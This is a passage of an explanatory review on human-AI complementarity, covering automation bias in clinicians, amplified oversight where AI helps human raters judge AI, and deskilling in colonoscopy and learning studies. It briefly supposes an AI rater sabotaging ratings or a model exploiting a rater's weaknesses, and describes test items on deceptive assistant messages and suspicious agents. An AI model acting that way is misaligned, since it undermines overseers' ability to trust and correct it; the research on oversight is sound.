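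*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists diagnosis, test selection and treatment recommendations among the tasks on which language models reportedly outperform physicians. If they also do so outside simulated exams, the least favourable result in the table will become the usual one in medicine.

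The averages may still understate what people could learn to do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave participants 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without telling them the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included any such feedback. When people received explanations of the AI's answers but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.31$). When people received both, the combination tended to do better ($g = 0.30$), though the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero.

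No study in the set assigned feedback at random, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. The idea is still plausible, because a person can't learn when to override an AI if she never finds out which overrides were right. Radiologists may wait a year to find out, and Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

Comparing the pair with the AI alone is also not always relevant. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the hospital can't use the AI alone, so it makes sense to ask only whether the AI helps the doctor. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) go further in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, arguing that trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often fail to capture when a tool is useful to clinicians. For example, a tool may predict sepsis correctly without helping a doctor decide what to do next. This is a reason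 to measure more than accuracy, but a hospital that counts on its doctors to catch the AI's errors still needs to check whether they do.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

The ECG readers seldom gave up a correct answer, but in other experiments doctors readily followed wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

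*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 that tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the experimenters planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

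Physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given suggestions with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Viewing the suggestions was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The scores average over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the drop on the cases with errors was about twice the overall difference.

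The trial shows that wrong advice led to worse diagnoses than right advice did, even among trained physicians. It is weaker evidence of automation bias in the strict sense, because the outcome was the physician's final answer, which doesn't distinguish someone who abandoned a correct diagnosis (100) from someone who never had one (000). Part of the 14-point difference also comes from good suggestions helping the comparison group. A third group without any AI would have shown how much of the difference was harm from wrong advice.

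Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave a wrong answer with a convincing explanation. Laypeople gained about 13% in accuracy from such explanations when the AI was right and lost about 21% when it was wrong.

Differences in procedure may explain some of this disagreement. The clinicians in the seven datasets had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which makes it easier to stick with a judgement, whether right or wrong.

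## Testing whether people still catch errors when AI helps them check AI

A rater who accepts a wrong answer from an AI system while developers are training a model can affect everyone who later uses that model, whereas a doctor who accepts one harms a single patient. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that human judgement enters at every stage of making a model behave well. People select training data, state which answers they prefer, audit the finished system and monitor it in use.

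Voudouris and colleagues, whose lead author works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), name five bottlenecks in this supervision:

- *Biased and context-sensitive judgement.* The same answer may get a higher score if it follows a bad one.
- *Plural and contested values.* Careful raters can still disagree about whether a joke is cruel.
- *Limited attention and throughput.* An agent can produce more text in an hour than a person can read in a day.
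- *Limited counterfactual reasoning.* To judge an agent's decision, a rater has to imagine what would have happened if it had done something else.
- *Expertise-limited verification.* Someone who can't follow a proof can't tell whether it is correct.

Hiring more raters helps with the third bottleneck but not with errors that most raters share, because averaging their scores doesn't remove a preference they all have, such as one for confident answers. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* therefore asks how to design evaluations that limit these systematic errors. Lack of expertise matters more as AI systems take on harder work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when a research task has no clear test of success, human approval does not indicate that the work is correct.

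The proposed remedy is to have AI help people judge AI, which researchers at Google DeepMind call *amplified oversight*. An AI assistant might look up sources for a rater, point out flaws or do part of the checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) prefer this to leaving the judging to AI alone, because an AI rater may have weaknesses that a model can exploit, or may one day sabotage the ratings. They also argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions about what people want.

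When a reader disagreed with the Alignment Forum post of *Human-AI Complementarity*, the researchers replied that they weren't claiming that randomly chosen people would be better than AI at putting human values into words or applying them. How well people do this depends on conditions such as time pressure and expertise. So the case for keeping people involved rests partly on how well they judge in practice, and on whether AI help improves or worsens their judgement.

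### Which kinds of help led raters astray

Jain and colleagues tested amplified oversight on fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users, and had specially trained raters establish whether each was accurate. They built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

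The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual paid raters without help were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right on 60.5%, while the raters' majority vote was right on 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The next experiment asked whether the fact-checker could help people with the sentences it found difficult. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people, saw different parts of its output. One group saw nothing, and another saw two opposing cases, as in a debate. These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences:

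| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the others. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, and raters got 86% of those right, which contributes 52 points to their average accuracy of 69.8%. The remaining 18 points must come from the 39.5% of sentences the AI got wrong, so raters got about 45% of those right.

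Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' average accuracy by 2.5 points, a difference that could be chance. On the sentences where the AI was wrong, it lowered their accuracy by about 16 points, a fall too large to be chance. Raters also relied too much on the AI when they saw only a verdict and a confidence score, even though the instructions and the display warned them that the AI could be wrong. In a separate experiment, offering a bonus of an hour's pay for accurate work didn't remove the problem.

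Search results with selected quotations were the only help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. A bare list of search results made no difference. The debate didn't cause overreliance, but it didn't help either, perhaps because raters had twice as much text to read and stopped paying attention.

When raters who saw the quotations judged the 280 sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, up from 89.3%. Some of this gain probably came from practice, because the researchers had opened this round to all previous participants. In a later round, with still more practised raters, the combined accuracy of raters and AI was 90.3% when the raters had no help and 90.5% when they saw quotations. Showing those raters the AI's full output, including its confidence, reduced their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to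 70.0%. It seems safest to conclude that quotations can help beginners and do little harm, while verdicts can harm both beginners and practised raters.

Sending people only the sentences on which the AI was unsure also prevented them from correcting errors where it was fairly confident. The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 sent to people. Because people never saw the other 125, even perfect raters could not have raised the combined accuracy above 93.5%. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure its benefit, so they may have overestimated the benefit for new sentences.

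### When people have little to add

Fact-checking could be an unusually favourable case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on 1,886 questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 paid participants answered the questions. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of them. Choosing between the human and AI answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions in a test set of 952.

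Xu and colleagues then gave people help with the 191 questions on which the AI was least confident. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so people with this help did not clearly outperform it. They seem to have improved mostly by adopting the AI's correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

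Splitting each question into parts, and asking people to answer the parts the AI was unsure about, improved results on reading comprehension by 25 points and on fact-finding by 10 points, but did not help with detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively.

### How many errors people could correct

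The largest test so far focuses on judgements that matter for safety. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items were about whether a household robot should carry out an order, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether an agent was behaving suspiciously. Others covered facts, reasoning, fairness or which of two replies a user had preferred.

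The researchers recruited 416 raters through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and collected 35,613 judgements. Each item received three judgements in each of three conditions, one without help and two with different kinds of help. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters as a *committee's* answer and compared it with the answers of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

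Let $H=1$ if the committee is right and $A=1$ if the model is right, with 0 for wrong. Shi and colleagues define

$$\text{opportunity} = \Pr(H=1, A=0) \qquad \text{risk} = \Pr(H=0, A=1)$$

The *opportunity* is the share of items on which using the human answer would correct the model. The *risk* is the share on which using it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Perfect selection* means always picking the right answer when either the human or the model has it. Its accuracy equals the model's accuracy plus the opportunity, and is the same kind of upper limit that applied to the ECG readers.

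Without help, committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and only Sonnet was right on 15.5% (the risk). Perfect selection, which means choosing the right answer whenever either had it, would therefore reach 78.0%. For Gemini, the opportunity was 13.2% and perfect selection would reach 76.6%.

People were especially good at recognising danger. On one group of household tasks, they refused 48 unsafe orders that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that they accepted. But they also refused 15 safe orders that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 1 that they accepted. When checking trading agents' reports to their managers, people accepted 31 honest reports that Sonnet had called deceptive.

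Pairing Sonnet with a second model would have helped less than pairing it with a committee. On the items that Shi and colleagues held back for testing, perfect selection between the two models' answers would reach 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for a model and a committee. The models' errors overlapped more with each other than with human errors. So people who are less accurate than an AI system can still be useful for checking it.

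These figures don't show how often people would correct AI in ordinary work, because Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which both people and AI made mistakes. They dropped several benchmarks because a model already scored about 96%, which left at most about 4% of its answers for a person to correct.

### How average accuracy hides lost corrections

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In *top-N assistance*, Sonnet offered three candidate answers with a short reason for each, and the rater chose one or wrote her own. The candidates appeared in random order without confidence scores, so she could not tell which one the model ranked highest. In *iterative subtask delegation*, Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then split unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for her to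 review.

Overall, human accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with candidate answers and to 64.5% with subtasks. But on the items that Sonnet had got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers, and on those that Gemini had got wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks.

Converting these percentages to counts per 1,000 items shows how both can be true:

| Raters and comparison model | Right where the model was right | Right where the model was wrong | Right in all | Limit with perfect selection |
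|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, against Sonnet | 498 of 653 | 127 of 347 | 625 | 780 |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 546 of 653 | 71 of 347 | 617 | 724 |
| No help, against Gemini | 493 of 634 | 132 of 366 | 625 | 766 |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 565 of 634 | 80 of 366 | 645 | 714 |

With Sonnet's help, raters answered 48 more items correctly where Sonnet was right, and 56 fewer where it was wrong. Their total fell by only 8, but they corrected 44% fewer of Sonnet's errors. The gains were of little use for oversight, because Sonnet alone would have answered those items correctly.

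The results with Gemini are more troubling for anyone who judges by average accuracy. Committees with its help scored 66.5% on the held-back items, compared with 64.6% for unassisted committees and 64.9% for Gemini alone. This is complementarity, so human correction, in the sense of the correction theorem, also held. Yet these committees corrected about 40% fewer of Gemini's errors than people working without help. An organisation that wants the most accurate verdicts might reasonably accept this, but one that employs people to catch the model's errors should not.

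Hiding the model's ranking didn't protect raters from its mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on the items about preferred replies. In one conversation, an assistant gave an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive. Sonnet's candidates included this judgement, but two of the three raters who saw them chose the candidate describing the reply as truthful.

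Subtasks often left people with little to contribute. In the dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so the raters were mostly reviewing its answers. The proportion of unsafe household robot plans that people judged correctly fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

One reason for caution is that Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. They also tested candidate answers only with Sonnet and subtasks only with Gemini, so any difference between the two methods could be due to the models. The raters were crowd workers. Specialists might hold on to correct judgements better, but this is uncertain, since radiologists followed false suggestions about mammograms.

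The assistants also lacked web search, which the comparison models had on the factual tasks. The lack of search probably explains much of a 26-point fall in accuracy on one fact-finding dataset with candidate answers. It is a weaker explanation for the lost corrections, since a model that is wrong with web search will usually be wrong without it.

The finding is still credible because Jain and colleagues saw the same pattern with a different model and task when they showed raters verdicts. Xu and colleagues did not see this pattern, but their participants knew so few of the answers that their accuracy could not have fallen much.

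### Why it is hard to choose between the answers

An organisation could keep AI from influencing its raters by collecting human and AI answers separately and choosing between them afterwards. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, each with up to three rules for choosing. Even when they counted only the rule that did best on the test items, the chosen answers averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate of the two sources.

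The results are slightly better when all the test questions are pooled. Choosing the side whose answers agreed more with each other scored 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. But perfect selection between the two sides would have scored 79.1%, so the rule captured less than a tenth of the possible gain.

Confidence is a poor guide to who is right. If you pick one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet at random, the right one will have the higher confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for the human raters, whose confidence is measured by how much they agree. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts on 39 items that people had judged correctly. The rule counted this consistency as certainty, so it kept the wrong answers.

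Having a language model read each question and decide who should answer didn't solve this. In the three datasets on robots, deception and suspicious agents, that method and the confidence rule both missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections. In the other five datasets, the corrections missed by both made up only 3% to 4%. The existing rules therefore fail most often on the judgements where developers most want human oversight.

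### What a fair test requires

A test of assisted raters needs an unassisted comparison group and separate accuracy figures for items the AI got wrong. The comparison is easy to bias by accident. In an early version of their data, Shi and colleagues had about seven unassisted answers per item on one dataset but about three assisted ones. Larger groups vote more accurately, so AI help looked worse than it was. On another dataset, their software discarded 26% of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the assisted answers. Correcting this removed most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset.

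The reference answers also need checking. In one item, the answer counted as correct was to refuse an order to slice a potato without guidance, which Shi and colleagues call debatable. In the items about which reply a user preferred, raters could not see the earlier conversation that had shaped the user's choice.

The number of AI errors in the test matters more than the number of items. An organisation needs roughly 120 AI errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 37% to 21% in the share of errors people correct. If its AI system is wrong 5% of the time, it needs about 2,400 items with known answers per group. It could use a smaller set by planting errors, but the result would apply only to errors that resemble the planted ones.

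## Testing whether people keep and gain skills

A doctor who catches an AI system's errors today may not catch them after a year of working with it. Most tests of how well people and AI work together measure people's ability in a single session, so they can't show whether using the AI changes that ability. Measuring such a change requires a longer test, in which people use the AI for a while and then do the task without it.

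### What the test has to compare

Comparing a person's unassisted performance before and after she used AI can mislead. Learners improve with practice, so a learner who improved a little while using AI might have improved more without it. An expert's results may fall because her cases have become harder.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, compare her instead with how she would have performed at the same moment if she had never used AI. They call the difference the *skilling effect*:

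$$\text{skilling effect at time } t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,Y_{it}(1,\dots,1,0) - Y_{it}(0,\dots,0,0)\,\big]$$

$Y_{it}$ is the outcome of the decision that person $i$ makes at time $t$, and $N$ is the number of people. The brackets list her decisions through time $t$, with 1 for each decision made with AI and 0 for each made without it. Both terms end in 0 because she makes the current decision alone. A negative effect suggests deskilling, and a positive effect suggests "upskilling".

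Suppose three people take a test without AI, scored out of 100, before and after a year of using it:

| | Before | After a year with AI | After a year without AI | Change over the year | Skilling effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who loses skill | 80 | 70 | 80 | −10 | −10 |
| Learner who gains less | 40 | 60 | 70 | +20 | −10 |
| Expert whose cases get harder | 80 | 70 | 70 | −10 | 0 |

A before-and-after comparison would miss the AI's harm to skill in the learner's case and wrongly attribute harm to it in the last one. The skilling effect avoids both errors, but it gives the same figure for skill an expert has lost and skill a learner never gained. Researchers still need the "before" score to distinguish the two, which matters because an expert might recover a lost skill with some practice, while a learner would have to acquire it from the beginning.

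Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a year of AI use, so the test needs a comparison group, preferably one chosen at random. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some doctors have AI throughout, some never have it, some start using it in different months, and some begin with it and lose it in different months. Each month, the researchers compare the doctors who have just lost the AI with those who have not yet had it. The trial needs many doctors, because only a few lose the AI in any one month.

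Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 took account of how people's behaviour changes as they keep using it.

### The first day without AI

Suppose a radiologist finds 90 of 100 tumours with an AI tool and 80 of 100 on the day it breaks down. If she also found 80 before she ever used it, the drop comes from losing the tool's help, not from a decline in her skill.

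If she used to find 85, she is doing worse than before, but the decline may be temporary. She may have stopped searching the edges of the scan because the tool always marked them, or she may be rushing because she is used to having a second check. A few days without the tool could correct either habit. Forgetting what a rare tumour looks like is more serious, since she may not see another one for months.

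The skilling effect measures the first unassisted decision after a period of AI use, so it combines all these causes. To separate them, researchers have to keep testing people for weeks after they lose the AI. The staggered trial allows this because doctors who lose the AI do not get it back during the trial. If the gap closes without retraining, habit or attention probably caused it.

### Experienced doctors in Poland

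The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. Hospitals judge these doctors, called endoscopists, partly by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one such growth. Patients whose doctors have higher rates tend to get fewer cancers later.

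In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 installed an AI system for marking suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

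In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations on days without AI (22.4%). The 95% interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall appeared at all four centres and remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

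However, the study has no comparison group of endoscopists who went without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra workload might explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues could not check whether the endoscopists were hurrying, because they had no record of how long each inspection took.

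The patients differed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are more than twice as common in patients over 60 as in younger ones. The adjustment accounted for age only by grouping patients as under 60 or 60 and older. It also couldn't fully account for why patients were examined, because the reason was unknown for more than a third of them.

The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

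The results from the days with AI also make lost skill a less convincing explanation. Earlier trials suggest that AI raises the detection rate by about eight points, so if only unassisted skill had declined, the rate with AI should have been well above the original 28.4%. It was 25.3% (186 of 734). The shortfall could be chance, but it suggests that something lowered detection on all days, such as heavier workloads or patients with fewer adenomas. Or the endoscopists may have become less careful even when the AI was on.

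Margondai and colleagues cite a published objection that the endoscopists should have found fewer advanced adenomas per colonoscopy if they had lost skill, but the number did not fall. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the endoscopists found only about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations, and the study could not have ruled out a rise or fall of about half that number.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI helped them, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. These are changes in attention rather than knowledge, so they might disappear soon after people stop using the AI.

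A hospital also needs to record performance before it introduces AI, because someone who saw only the second period's figures would conclude that AI had raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Wang and Baiocchi show that trials that switch AI on and off between the same person's cases generally give biased results if earlier use affects later decisions. If AI use had weakened the endoscopists' unassisted work, such a trial would overstate the AI's benefit.

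### Studies that found no decline

*Augmentation or erosion?* identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill through using AI, but studies in Japan and Norway also bear on the question. In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists for three years at one hospital where half of the examination rooms had AI. The study included 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), and compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it.

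Unassisted detection did not decline. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived continued to improve in the rooms without it, and the rest showed no significant change. But the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so it can't show whether those who improved would have done so faster without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, welcomes the result but notes that none of the participants were beginners and that some of the researchers had developed the AI system.

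The adenoma detection rate may also be the wrong measure. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that endoscopists found large adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the system may distract doctors with trivial growths. But the researchers matched patients rather than assigning them at random, so more patients with cancer may have been examined in the rooms without AI. Either way, a test that counts only whether a doctor found at least one adenoma could miss a decline in the most important skill, which is finding large adenomas and cancers.

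In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how endoscopists in Norway performed after they stopped using AI. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having each performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm the type of growth.

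| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group. Of the six experienced endoscopists, three did better after the AI and three did worse.

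Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. This would fit a change in attention that disappears when people no longer expect help. But the results would be the same if AI had never caused a decline in Poland.

The Norwegian trial does not rule out some loss of skill. Its results for experienced endoscopists are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also averaged each person's results over the whole period after the AI was removed. For most of them, that period included dozens of examinations or more, so a fall that lasted a week would barely show. The experienced group may also never have come to rely on the AI, because it did not improve their results.

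It is also unclear whether the inexperienced endoscopists learned as much as they should have. Their adjusted detection rate hardly changed between their first and last periods, which were about 17 months apart on average. There was no comparison group learning without AI to show how much improvement to expect. The expected improvement may be very small. Pedersen and colleagues cite another study in which trainees' detection rates stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies.

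The colonoscopy studies give a hospital good reason to measure how well its own doctors perform without AI, but don't establish that AI causes a lasting loss of skill.

### Which skills pilots lose

Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Casner and others, which found that pilots who had used automation for years could still handle the controls well but had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next.

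Those are the skills a person needs to supervise a machine. An airline that tested only whether its pilots could land by hand might therefore conclude that automation had done no harm. Similarly, a test for programmers who use coding agents should include finding the cause of a fault as well as writing code.

### Students and programmers who learn with AI

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with either an ordinary chatbot, an AI tutor that gave hints instead of complete answers, or no AI. All the students later took an exam without AI.

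Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as those without AI in the exam. The tutor's hints therefore removed most or all of the harm, but higher practice scores did not mean that students in either group had learned more.

Shen and Tamkin found a similar problem among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 developers to complete short tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half. In a quiz afterwards, the developers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer needs to notice that an agent's code is wrong. The developers with the assistant weren't significantly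 faster at the tasks either.

Some of the developers learned well with the assistant. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) note in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* that Shen and Tamkin identified ways of using it that kept people mentally engaged and preserved their learning. One was to ask it for explanations. However, the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

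Learning may also suffer because people give up sooner. Wu and colleagues cite experiments on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension from *AI assistance reduces persistence and hurts independent performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). People did better while they had AI help, but afterwards they persisted less and performed worse on their own. The effect appeared after use too brief for someone to forget how to do arithmetic, so it seems more likely to reflect reduced effort or practice than the loss of an established skill. An hour of working alone might reverse it.

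### The logic-puzzle experiment

Wu and colleagues tried to find out which part of AI use interferes with learning. They gave 124 adults puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order, using five clues. Each solved puzzle earned one point. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned conditions, then alone again for about eight minutes. One group had no AI in the middle period. The other two could click a button to reveal the correct position of one object, losing 0.1 points per click in one group and 0.18 in the other.

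Cheaper help led people to ask more often, an average of 6.7 times compared with 3.3. Everyone got better at the puzzles, but those with cheap help improved least:

| Group | Gain in correct objects per minute | Time per puzzle in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive AI help | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap AI help | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

In the last period, the groups were equally accurate, but the people with cheap help took longer to solve the puzzles. The difference in speed between them and the no-AI group is fairly clear. The evidence for a difference in gains is weaker because it passes only a lenient statistical test. Either way, the people with cheap help failed to gain skill rather than losing skill they already had.

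The experiment also shows that performance with AI is a poor guide to performance without it. Wu and colleagues used people's results from the middle period to predict their results in the last one. The predictions were too high for those who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't. A manager could similarly overestimate how well her staff would cope with an AI outage if she judged by their work on normal days.

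People who spent more of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help improved more, but how often they asked did not predict improvement. An extra minute of independent work during the 20 minutes was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. The estimate is uncertain, and Wu and colleagues did not assign how long people worked alone, so more motivated people may have both worked alone longer and learned more.

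### Customer-service staff who kept their gains

People can also learn from AI and keep what they learn. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-service agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant read each customer's messages and suggested replies, which the agent could use, change or ignore. It had learned from past conversations, including those of the company's best agents. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced agents improved the most.

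The assistant occasionally failed, so the researchers could see how agents worked without it. During these outages, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The gains were larger for agents who had used it longer and followed its suggestions more closely.

The outages were rare, and the evidence covers how quickly agents worked, not how well they would handle an unfamiliar problem. But it comes from months of real work, and it contradicts the simple view that people learn less the more closely they follow an AI system.

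### Why some people learn and others don't

The difference may depend on whether the AI does the part of the work that a person needs to practise. A mathematics student needs to practise finding solutions, and a chatbot that supplies them takes that practice away. A new customer-service agent needs to learn what good replies look like. The assistant shows her hundreds of them, and she still has to judge whether each one fits the customer. The same problems come up repeatedly, so she can use what she remembers.

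This would explain why hints do less harm than answers. Wu and colleagues cite a chess experiment by Poulidis and others, which found that the effects of AI advice depend on whether it tells players what to do or draws their attention to something important. Similarly, a programmer still has to find the bug if a coding agent points to the function that contains it, but she only has to approve the change if the agent repairs the function.

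Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. This may be because a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to decide what to calculate. Generative AI can do both, so Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether the calculator results apply to it.

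Experience probably matters too. An expert who practised a skill for years before using AI has more to lose but may lose it slowly, while a learner who hands the same work to AI may never acquire the skill. The available results fit this, but they are only roughly comparable, because the studies of experts are mostly about spotting growths on a screen and the studies of learners are mostly about reasoning. No study described here gives experts and learners the same AI help and compares both groups with similar people who never had it.

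For an organisation that relies on people to correct its AI system, slower learning may be a more serious problem than skill loss. Its current experts may keep their skills for years, but slower learning affects the trainees who will replace them. Testing senior staff would not reveal this harm until they began to retire. Bainbridge worried about this with plant operators who had never run the process by hand.

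### What the studies leave untested

Most of the experiments with learners lasted less than a few hours. The mathematics study took several sessions, and only the customer-service and colonoscopy studies followed people at work for months or years. None of the colonoscopy studies had a comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. Margondai and colleagues cite research linking habitual use of satellite navigation to a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years, but people who were already losing their sense of direction may have used it more.

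Whether people can regain a lost skill is also largely untested. The Norwegian trial removed the AI but found no clear loss of skill to recover from. None of these studies retrained people who had clearly lost a skill and measured how long it took to return. A hospital that plans to retrain its radiologists if the AI fails therefore can't know from this research whether to allow a week or a year.

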